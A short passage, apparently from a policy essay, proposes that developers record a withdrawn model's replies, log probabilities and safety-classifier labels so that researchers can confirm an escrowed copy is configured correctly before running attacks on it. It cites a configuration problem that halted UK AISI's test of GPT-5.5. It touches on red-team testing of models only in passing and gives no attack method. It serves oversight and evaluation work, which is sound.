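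Researchers would also need a way to check that they had received the right system. A configuration problem prevented UK AISI from completing its test of GPT-5.5. Before withdrawing a model, the developer could record its replies and log probabilities for a set of harmless prompts, along with the classifiers' labels for some borderline ones. Researchers could run the same prompts on the escrowed copy before trying any attacks. If the results didn't match, they would know to fix the configuration first.
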